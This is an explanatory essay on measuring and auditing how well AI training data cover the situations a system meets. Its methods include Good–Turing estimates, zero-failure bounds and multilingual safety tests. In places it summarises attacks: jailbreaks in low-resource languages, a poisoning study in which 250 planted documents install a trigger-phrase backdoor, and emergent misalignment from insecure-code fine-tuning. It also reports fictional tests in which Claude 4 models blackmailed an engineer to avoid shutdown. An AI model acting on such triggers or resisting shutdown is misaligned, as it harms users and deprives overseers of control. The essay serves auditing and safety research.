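In another experiment, the researchers tied some words to a single role, so that a word might appear only as A during training. As the share of such words rose from none to all, the flip rate fell from 98% to nearly zero, though the models still answered almost every familiar problem correctly. When the researchers reversed the roles, models trained on a 100-word vocabulary with every word tied to one role failed, while models with larger vocabularies continued to succeed.

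The type of network made little difference. Abstract roles also appeared in a much simpler network without the attention mechanism that defines a transformer. But with vocabularies of 50 or 100 words, the flip rate eventually rose sharply if training continued long after the models had learned the task. The variety of the data had not changed, so no measure of the dataset alone could have predicted the rise.

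### What should an auditor count?

These results give little support to coverage of strings as a predictor of behaviour, except for narrow tasks such as copying an answer from a passage. They give more support to coverage of concepts, which an auditor can already count in a real corpus. Models tend to perform worse on rare concepts in both images and text. The hospital could use its count of drug pairs to decide which questions to test first, but it couldn't treat a particular count as a pass mark, because the relationship between examples and performance has no natural threshold.

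Coverage of skills is harder to assess, because none of these studies counted skills in a training set. The results of Boglioni and colleagues show how broad a category can be even when it sounds like a single skill. A cell for deciding whether one sentence follows from another would have included both OPT's 86% on MNLI and its chance-level performance on PAWS.

Task variety has the strongest causal evidence, because Goddard and colleagues and Li and Webb changed the training tasks and observed the effect. It is also the hardest kind of coverage to measure outside a laboratory. Goddard and colleagues could measure the angle between any two of their tasks, but nobody has an equivalent measure of the distance between a refund request and a tenancy dispute, so a developer can add more varied tasks but can't say what share of the possible tasks they represent.

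Li and Webb's experiment with tied words suggests a check that doesn't require a complete list of tasks, which is to search the training data for attributes that always go with the same outcome. Suppose the kitchen shop's past conversations include hundreds of gift-card orders, all of which happened to end in a refusal. Every gift-card cell might pass the shop's threshold, yet an agent trained on those conversations could learn to refuse anyone who paid by gift card. If the shop finds this pattern in its data, it can add examples of gift-card orders that don't end in a refusal.

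## How much can a sample reveal about what is missing?

A developer who has no complete list of an agent's tasks can still estimate how often the agent will get a new kind of task. Suppose the developer trains an agent on a log of 10,000 customer tasks and sorts them into kinds, such as "move a meeting" or "merge two spreadsheets". If 800 kinds occur exactly once, there is about an 8% chance (800 ÷ 10,000) that the next task will be of a kind that isn't in the log.

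This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the missing mass, the probability that the next case is of a kind not yet in the sample. If N₁ kinds occur once in a sample of n cases,

missing mass ≈ N₁ ÷ n.

To see why, we can take one task out of the log and treat it as the next to arrive. It is new only if its kind occurs once in the full log. Repeating this for each of the 10,000 tasks gives 800 new ones. *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) describes the estimate in this leave-one-out form. The calculation doesn't require the total number of kinds or the names of the missing ones, so the developer can do it without a reference set.

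The same method works with a higher threshold. A developer may want at least 30 examples of each kind of task. The chance that the next task belongs to a kind with fewer than 30 examples is about the share of logged tasks whose kind occurs 30 times or fewer. If 2,600 of the 10,000 logged tasks belong to such kinds, the chance is about 26%.

The estimate is fairly precise for a log of this size. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61 ÷ n for n tasks, so with 10,000 tasks the typical error is at most 0.8 percentage points. For a 95% confidence upper bound, the developer can use a formula from the proofs in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026). The formula adds √(3 ln(3 ÷ 0.05) ÷ n), or 3.5 points, to the estimate, which gives a bound of 11.5%.

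Very small estimates are less reliable. If only two kinds occurred exactly once, the estimate would be 0.02%, and the true figure could easily be several times higher. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no method can guarantee a small error relative to the true value without assumptions about how common the kinds are. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that if their frequencies follow a power law, Good–Turing improves with sample size about as fast as any method can.

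The developer needs Good–Turing here because the log is also the training set. With a second log not used for training, the developer could count the tasks in it whose kind does not appear in the training set.

### Merging and splitting kinds

The 8% depends on what the developer counts as one kind. These invented figures all describe the same 10,000 tasks:

| Two tasks are of the same kind if they share | Kinds that occur once | Estimated missing mass |
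|---|---|---|
| The general action, such as "send a message" | 30 | 0.3% |
| The specific task | 800 | 8% |
| The specific task, the program and the state of the account | 4,500 | 45% |
| The exact wording of the request | 9,700 | 97% |

Each figure can be correct for its own definition. Splitting kinds never lowers the estimate, because a task that is the only one of its kind in the sample is still the only one after the split. A developer who wants a low figure can therefore merge kinds, just as the makers of the pedestrian detector could raise its coverage by merging cells.

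Another approach is to measure how similar cases are instead of sorting them into kinds. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) defines missing mass as the probability that the next case lies further than a chosen distance from every case in the sample. The estimate is the share of sampled cases with no other sampled case within that distance. For 10,000 messages, no two identical, Yi's results imply a typical error below 5 percentage points for any rule about which messages count as similar, provided someone fixed the rule in advance. But choosing the distance is the same decision as choosing how finely to divide the kinds.

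### What a clean test proves

An agent may handle a new kind of task well and still fail on a familiar one, so a developer also needs to test for failures. If an agent fails on a share p of cases, the chance that it passes all of n independent, randomly chosen cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that fails on 10% of cases has about a 12% chance of passing 20 in a row, so 20 straight passes are weak evidence against a 10% failure rate.

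The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3 ÷ n.

| Cases passed without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

China's standard for generative AI suggests at least 20 or 50 test questions per risk, so even a perfect score on one risk is compatible with a failure rate of 14% or 6%, respectively. These figures apply only if the questions are a random sample of what users ask, but the provider chooses them.

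Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

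Fleets have grown since then. At the same pace, the 4,488 cars in Waymo's November recall would cover 275 million miles in 102 days. But those cars already carry passengers, so they would produce the evidence after the release it was meant to justify.

The required distance also grows with each fatal crash. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) calculated that a company would need to drive 403 million miles in total after one fatal crash and 535 million after two, using a benchmark that works out at about one fatal crash per 85 million miles. They add that changing the system may require further testing. A company that updates its software every month may never drive 275 million miles with any one version.

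### Light and heavy tails

Engineers normally fix the failures they find, so the failure rate should fall as testing continues. How far it falls depends on how many kinds of failure there are. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two invented cases. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and its makers drive a billion miles and fix everything they find. In the first case the surprises come from a few fairly common kinds (a light tail), and in the second from a great many rare ones (a heavy tail). The counts of kinds that occur follow from his figures:

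| | Light tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises in a billion miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds that occur at least once | All 100 | About 995 |
| Kinds that occur exactly once | Almost certainly none | About 990 |
| Average distance between surprises after all the fixes | Practically no surprises left | 1.01 million miles |

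With the heavy tail, a billion miles of testing and nearly a thousand repairs make the car about 1% safer. The engineers don't know beforehand which tail they have, but they can use Good–Turing to find out afterwards. If they treat the 1,000 surprises as the sample, the estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is 0% with the light tail and 99% with the heavy one.

Koopman's figures are illustrative, and he puts a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. Repairs can also do more good than the table suggests. As *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) points out, engineers can generalise from what they have seen to whole classes of unusual situations. If each repair also dealt with nine similar kinds of surprise that hadn't occurred yet, the distance between surprises would rise to about 1.1 million miles, which is still far below the light-tail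 figure.

More recently, Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* argues that robotaxi companies have in effect accepted that they can't catch every rare case. They employ remote assistants to help when a car can't determine what to do, but the car has to detect that it needs help. Koopman also notes that retraining on a known problem can fail, citing a school district that tried to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses.

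### Facts that occur once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the missing mass to predict errors. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out the way it can work out a sum it has never seen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a model that has only been pre-trained to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

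The Good–Turing method uses the birthdays that appear once in the training data to estimate how much of the probability belongs to people whose birthdays never appear. Pre-training pushes the model to match the overall distribution of text, which includes these people's birthdays, so the model produces dates for them too. It has no pattern to follow, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are wrong.

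The exact result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2 ÷ E − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ.

s is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by N, the number of training examples. E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's high-probability answers occur in its own output and how often they occur in the training data. With s = 20%, perfect calibration and a billion examples, the minimum error rate is 19%. With a million examples it is 8%, because the third term is much larger.

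Kalai and colleagues stress that such errors are inevitable only for models straight from pre-training. Post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know", but the model then loses calibration as they define it. An earlier version of the theorem, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), left out prompts and "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) separates two conclusions people draw from that version: that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate, and that its hallucination rate roughly equals the missing mass. The second depends on strong assumptions, including that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

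Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link by controlling how often facts appeared in training. They began with simple models that choose each word based on the one before, trained on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. On the simplest reading of the theorem, it would have risen twice as much, but the theorem subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Small language models trained on invented biographies also hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once.

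Miao and Kearns then repeated 5% of the biographies ten times late in training. This cut hallucination by about 40% in one small model but increased it in the two GPT-2 models they tried. Those two improved only when the repetition came early, by 8–10%. The strength of the relationship varied so much between models and datasets that they used the bound as a guide and didn't try to turn it into a formula for predicting error rates.

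New statements can also be true. Uzunoglu and colleagues drop the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely, because scientific knowledge makes some guesses better than others. If each plausible candidate has a one-in-ten chance of being true, a model that proposes such candidates should produce one discovery for every nine falsehoods. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, varying the share of training facts that appeared only once. Models trained with a larger share of these facts made more discoveries, counted as exact matches with results published after the models' training data ended. Missing mass therefore measures novelty, and the effect of novelty on the error rate depends on how well the model can guess.

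### Forecasting rare behaviour

If none of 1,000 test prompts causes a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures over a million uses. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in a thousand attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore get more information from a small test by estimating the probability, p, that each prompt causes a failure.

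They convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), because for the riskiest prompts the score tends to rise steadily with rarity. They fit a straight line,

log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

to the ten highest scores and extend it to prompts too rare to appear in the test. An invented line might look like this:

| Rarity of the prompt | Score | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
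| 1 in 100 | −1.5 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.0 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 37% |

A test of 1,000 prompts reaches about as far as the second row, and the last two rows are forecasts.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested 100 to 1,000 prompts and used the results to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. On multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, the average error was 5 percentage points.

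A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as accurate if the true figure were 10%. The researchers also never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and they drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

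They give two reasons why forecasts can be too low. The scores may curve upwards instead of following a line, or the test may lack a rare kind of prompt that later turns up. They built an example of the second problem in which specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, in which case the line describes only the milder prompts. The second problem might also explain why the original results were better. Jones and colleagues had a model generate all the prompts for each substance from one instruction, so their samples were probably more uniform than real conversations.

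Schwarzer and Niekum also fine-tuned models so that their riskiest scores followed a line more closely. This reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 in the example with optimised attacks, but by a factor of only 3.2 on the real toxic prompts.

### When the assumptions fail

Good–Turing and the zero-failure bound both require independent draws. If a test of 20 questions consists of four questions in five wordings each, and the model always treats the wordings alike, the upper bound on the failure rate is 53% instead of 14%. A log has the same problem if a few customers supply most of the tasks. One customer's script might submit an odd task 300 times, so the task looks common although nobody else would ask for it. The developer can allow for this by leaving out one customer at a time and counting how many of that customer's tasks are of a kind no other customer submitted.

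Removing duplicates causes the opposite error. Developers often delete repeated documents from a corpus. Every remaining document then occurs once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 100%. Developers have to count documents before deleting the duplicates, or count something that still recurs across different documents, such as facts.

Stable use is harder to ensure, because people bring new tasks to an agent as it improves. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest group and the later prompts from the others, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that a shift, however small by standard measures, can make the forecast arbitrarily wrong if the deployment is large enough. Attackers deliberately break the assumption of stable use by choosing inputs that cause failures.

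Sorting errors can raise or lower the estimate. If a classifier gave each of 200 ordinary tasks in the log a unique wrong label, the estimate would rise from 8% to about 10%. A classifier can also hide new cases by putting them in familiar kinds, as the kitchen shop's cells did with the message about the burned hand. Koopman gives a similar example from driving. A person resting a hand on a stop sign's fixed pole looks much like a road worker holding up a portable stop sign, but after stopping, the car should drive on in the first case and wait in the second.

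If the developer publishes the sorting rule in advance, an outsider with access to the log can still check a claim such as "at most 11.5% of tasks will be of kinds absent from this log". The outsider can repeat the count and then compare the claim with the next month's tasks, without anyone having to list the agent's possible tasks. If 15% of several thousand new tasks are of kinds absent from the log, either use has changed, the logged tasks were not independent, or someone applied the sorting rule inconsistently. But the figure doesn't measure how much harm the new tasks could do, so a developer whose agent can delete files still has to decide what the agent should do when a task matches nothing in the log.

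## Why do attackers and side effects of training make coverage harder to claim?

A log of ordinary use helps a developer predict what the next customer will ask, but not what someone will ask after spending a week looking for a request that the agent handles badly.

Suppose the kitchen shop's refund agent receives 10,000 ordinary messages a day and gets ten of them wrong. Then a customer discovers that it approves any refund under €50 if the message is in Welsh, and posts the trick on a forum. The next day 200 people use it. The agent now gets 210 of 10,200 messages wrong, so its failure rate has risen from 0.1% to 2.1%, although neither the agent nor its training data has changed.

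The 99.9% figure weights each kind of message by how often ordinary customers send it, but attackers send only the kinds that fail. Even someone who sent 1,000 ordinary messages at random would have a 63% chance of finding a failure, and software can send that many quickly. Attackers can improve those odds by varying messages that nearly worked.

Attacks become more common where a system is weak, unlike fog, which is equally common whether or not a pedestrian detector was trained on images of it. A coverage claim about attackers therefore has to hold for the worst cell, and a good average over all cells is little evidence of that.

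### Gaps between languages

Safety training has generally covered fewer kinds of input than models can understand. Researchers have measured this gap most often for languages, where it has narrowed in the largest models. *MultiJail*, a set of harmful prompts in several languages, revealed large differences between languages in models from 2023. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated the test on 13 newer models in ten languages. Answers were unsafe 24.5% of the time in the less-resourced languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% of the time in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed almost no gap. But Mistral Large 3 gave unsafe answers 8.8 percentage points more often in the less-resourced languages, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B did so 17.4 points more often.

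Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, wrote safe and unsafe prompts about local situations in ten African languages, with English versions of each. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they handled safety and for the quality of their language:

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
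|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same family as the top-scoring model, which may have raised that model's score a little. The weaker models' low scores also partly reflect poor language skills. Azime and colleagues found many cases where a model failed to help with a harmful request only because its answer was garbled. A developer who counted those answers as refusals would overestimate the model's safety, and the apparent safety could disappear in a later model with better language skills.

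The amount of text in a language doesn't reliably predict how safe a model is in it. Government AI institutes tested two open models in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). Human annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. On jailbreaks, acceptance fell to about 50% for at least one model in Japanese, Korean and Swahili, although Japanese and Korean have far more text online than Swahili. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in at least one other language.

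Claims to cover a language can also be weaker than they look. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) audited the Hausa, Swahili and French content of 20 safety datasets. They warn that a collection advertised as "14 languages, 20,000 examples" may have only a few hundred machine-translated prompts in one of those languages, checked by one person. They found no material on self-harm or sexual content written originally in Hausa or Swahili, so a dataset that covers both Hausa and self-harm may still lack coverage of self-harm in Hausa.

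Onuoha and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of attacks made after developers improved their defences. Translating a single harmful request into a less-resourced language had mostly stopped working, but longer conversations in the same languages still produced harmful answers 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language. Developers seem to have fixed the weakness that was easiest to test, and attackers can switch to another.

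### 250 planted documents

Attackers can also act before training, by planting text on websites that a developer is likely to collect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models hard to attack. Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study.

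Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data. They designed the documents to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' data. If the attack had required 0.1% of that data, as one earlier study assumed, it would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

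Producing gibberish is a fairly harmless fault, and leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters. But the number of planted examples also mattered more than their percentage when the researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further on a smaller dataset) to obey harmful requests after a trigger phrase. In another experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect of planted documents.

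A spot check would probably miss them. Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, 250 of them planted, and inspectors read 4,000 at random, the number in China's reference method. The chance that they see even one is

1 − (1 − 250 ÷ 100,000,000)^4,000 ≈ 1%.

Reviewers would have to read about 1.2 million documents for a 95% chance of finding a malicious one, and they would then have to recognise it as an attack. Even if they did, a rule that accepts a sample if 96% of it is clean would still pass the corpus. Ordinary tests of the model's behaviour would also miss the fault unless a tester happened to use the trigger phrase.

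Coverage measures can't reveal this problem because they check only whether enough data is present. The shuttle's engineers set a threshold of 200 examples per cell, which 250 documents would exceed. The corpus covers the attacker's chosen situation well, but that situation isn't on the developer's list.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training data can also unintentionally change a model's behaviour in unrelated situations. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were "misaligned", for example saying that AI should enslave humans or giving illegal advice. The original model gave no such answers. When they used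 the newer GPT-4.1 instead, the rate was about 50%. They call this effect emergent misalignment.

The effect didn't appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the intent the examples imply. An auditor who labelled only the code would give both insecure-code datasets the same labels.

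Later studies that they review found the effect with other narrow datasets, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%. But in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, insecure code has this effect only in versions specialised for coding, according to earlier work cited in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026).

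The percentages also depend on which questions, judge and cut-off scores researchers use, and most studies reuse a small set of questions (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). *Position* (2026) reports misalignment in 5.9% and 4.5% of coherent answers after training on two sets of harmless preferences, one of them about aesthetics. It concludes that the effect doesn't require malicious data, but a few false alarms by the AI judge could also produce rates that low.

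Some training data has effects that a reader couldn't predict from its content. In an experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could still become misaligned.

This undermines the assumption behind every cell count that an item matters only to the cell it falls in. Suppose the kitchen shop trains its agent on old conversations in which staff misled customers about guarantees. The agent might then give worse advice about gas safety, even if every gas example in the data is sound. A claim about how well the data prepare a system for one situation therefore also depends on items that never mention that situation.

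Developers may eventually be able to predict some of these effects. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment varied by question, and that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict its score on that question afterwards.

### Teaching principles instead of cases

If narrow bad examples can affect a model's behaviour everywhere, good principles might too. Safety would then not require an example of every case, just as a new nurse who understands why honesty matters doesn't need to practise every conversation where a lie would be tempting.

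Some of the best evidence for this comes from Anthropic. In fictional tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to a gap in coverage. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of chat, while in the tests the model acted on its own with tools. They tried several kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

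| Further training | Misbehaved |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | About 1% |
| A much smaller set of conversations advising users on *their* dilemmas | About 1% |

The last result is the strongest evidence for principles, because those conversations looked very different from the tests, with the user facing the dilemma and the model only giving advice. This model also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the tests. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even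 though the stories weren't about blackmail.

In another experiment, published in May 2026, Anthropic trained two models on identical examples of cheese preferences, after first training each on documents that explained those preferences by a different value. Each model's preferences on subjects absent from the examples, such as art and transport, then followed the value in its documents. The researchers call this a toy demonstration, but it shows that models trained on the same examples can generalise differently depending on the reasons given for them.

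These methods have limits. A blackmail rate of 19% is still high, and even Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on these dilemmas, gave different answers when asked what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had not fully adopted the character described in its training. They also don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

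The quality of the reasons strongly affected the misbehaviour rate. A model had rewritten each answer in the advice conversations to match the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19% instead of 1%. The datasets with and without the rewriting had the same subjects, so they would have scored about the same on a coverage count.

More varied training data also helped. When the researchers added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to chat-based safety training, the model improved faster on the dilemmas, even though the tools were of no use in the conversations. Principles reduce the number of situations that training data must include, but a developer still has to choose which untrained situations to test. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other scenarios. A rate of 1% on dilemmas that researchers wrote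 also doesn't show how the model would respond to someone who had spent weeks searching for one that makes it misbehave.

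## What would a coverage claim that others can check look like?

A developer can make a coverage claim that outsiders can check if it states what it counted, how it counted, and what it left out. The claim has to be narrow, because no developer can show that training data prepare a model for everything an attacker, or even an ordinary customer, might try. It needs eight fields. For each field, the last column gives a true statement by the kitchen shop about its refund agent, then the fact a reader would miss if the shop left that field out.

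| Field | What the developer states | True but misleading without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference set and its source | The list of situations, and where it came from | "We cover all 40 kinds of request." The shop took the 40 kinds from its training data. |
| Version date | The date of the list and of the data | "We cover every way of paying." The shop has since begun to accept instalments. |
| Counting rule | What makes a cell, and which data count | "We have examples of every order state and every way of paying." None is a returned order paid for by gift card. |
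| Threshold | The least data a cell needs | "No cell is empty." A hundred cells hold one conversation each. |
| Evidence | The dataset behind the count, and how to repeat it | "We counted 40,000 conversations." The agent trained on only 25,000 of them. |
| Labelling error | How often labels are wrong, and who measured it | "We have 36 complaints about gift cards." In 20 of them, the software mistook a discount code for a gift card. |
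| Known gaps and remainder | The cells that fall short, and how often new kinds of case will arrive | "We cover 90% of cells." The rest include every complaint about an order over €200. |
| Revision trigger | The events that end the claim | "An auditor confirmed our coverage." The shop has since raised the agent's refund limit from €50 to €500. |

It is easy to forget to state what would make a coverage claim expire. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They want each finding to come with a list of its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one fails.

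### The refund agent's claim

Here is the form filled in for the refund agent, whose domain has 270 cells. All the results are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference set and its source | 5 requests × 6 order states × 3 ways of paying × 3 price bands. The order states and ways of paying come from the payment software. Staff chose the rest. |
| Version date | 1 December 2026 |
| Counting rule | Full combinations, in training conversations only. Near-copies count once. |
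| Threshold | 30 correctly labelled conversations per cell, which takes a count of 36 |
| Evidence | 40,000 conversations, drawn at random from the past year. An auditor holds the counting program. |
| Labelling error | 4%, from 1,000 conversations that outside labellers checked |
| Known gaps and remainder | 243 cells pass (90%), and an annex names the other 27. About 1.5% of new messages will be of a kind absent from the data, and at most 3.3% with 95% confidence. |
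| Revision trigger | A new tool, way of paying, refund limit or underlying model; unseen kinds above 3.3% in a monthly sample; any harm that turned on a fact the cells don't record |

The labelling error determines the gap between 30 and 36. With 4% of the 40,000 labels wrong, 1,600 conversations are in the wrong cell, or about six per cell if they are spread evenly. They are probably spread unevenly, so the outside labellers should also read every conversation in the smallest cells.

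For the remainder, the shop also sorts messages by what the customer says happened. Every message about an order fits one of the 270 cells, so counting cells would never reveal a new kind. If 600 of the kinds in this second sorting occur exactly once in the 40,000 conversations, the estimated missing mass is 1.5%, and the margin, calculated as it was for the log of 10,000 tasks, shrinks to 1.8 percentage points.

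The message about the burned hand would set off the last trigger. The shop would have to add an attribute for danger or injury, which would double the list to 540 cells. If none of the new cells had enough examples, coverage would fall from 90% to a more accurate 45%, even though the agent and the data hadn't changed.

The shop can't fill in the form for the language model it bought.

### A general model's claim

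The developer of that language model could complete the form for some lists but not for others:

| Subject of the claim | Possible reference set | Fields the developer can fill |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | The EU's 24 official languages | All eight |
| Listed hazards | The 31 risks in China's standard | All eight, though four of the risks are catch-alls |
| Named tools | 20 tools, each with three outcomes: success, error, no reply | All eight for single calls, but not for long sequences |
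| All relevant scenarios | None | Version date, evidence and trigger, plus a remainder that depends on how the developer sorts requests |

The first two lists are more useful together. Pairing each of the 24 languages with each of the 31 hazards gives 744 cells, such as age discrimination in Maltese. At 50 examples per cell, the developer would need 37,200, a modest number for a large company. The number of combinations grows faster with tool calls. One call has 60 possible combinations of tool and outcome, and two calls in a row have 3,600.

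A developer can't divide "all relevant scenarios" into cells, so it can't set a threshold for each cell or name the cells that fall short. It can still sort a log of requests by kind and estimate how often new kinds arrive. For the rest, it could give a reasoned argument and log new scenarios, which is the fallback in Fraunhofer's catalogue. An honest developer would publish separate claims for languages, hazards and tools, and state that together they don't cover everything people ask for.

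### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

A developer that can't complete the whole form can still make a weaker claim. This table runs from the weakest to the strongest:

| Claim | Who can check it | Access needed | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources disclosed | Anyone can read it, but confirming it takes an auditor | Records of what the developer bought and collected | The sources may contain nothing on the subject |
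| Listed items present | Anyone, if the developer offers a public search | A search index | Each item may occur only once |
| Stated cells filled | An auditor with independent labellers | Examples from each cell | The list may omit what matters |
| Remainder bounded | An auditor, who can check again a month later | A log of use and the sorting rule | The few new kinds may be the dangerous ones |
| Performance shown in each cell | Any tester | The working system and fresh test cases | An attacker may know a trigger that no test contains |

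Software can already produce signed evidence for the weakest claim. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that runs the training itself and issues a signed list of ingredients, with fingerprints of the data and the model. So far the platform handles only tables and images.

The strongest claim needs no access to training data, but it takes a lot of testing. A tester needs 59 straight passes in one cell to show with 95% confidence that the agent fails in fewer than 5% of cases there. A claim about every cell needs more, because if 100 cells each had a failure rate of 5%, about five would pass all 59 tests by luck. The tester needs 168 straight passes in each of the 270 cells, or 45,360 in total, to have 95% confidence in all of them at once. The shop should still report the remainder, because these tests cover only the situations on its list.

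For the largest developers, an outside check would currently rest partly on trust. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of such companies. They describe the first as the peak of current practice. At the second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors have more access to non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors can rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

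### Proving which data went into a model

An auditor normally has to see the data to check that cells are full. But the shop can't publish its customers' conversations, and large developers treat their corpora as trade secrets. There are four main ways to prove something about data without publishing it.

A cryptographic commitment is a short fingerprint of a dataset. Changing a single letter produces a different fingerprint, so a developer who has published one can't secretly change the data later. The usual design is a Merkle tree, in which every item has its own fingerprint and a computer combines the fingerprints in pairs until one remains. The shop can then prove that a single conversation was in the set by revealing it along with about 16 other fingerprints. For a corpus of a billion documents, the proof would need 30.

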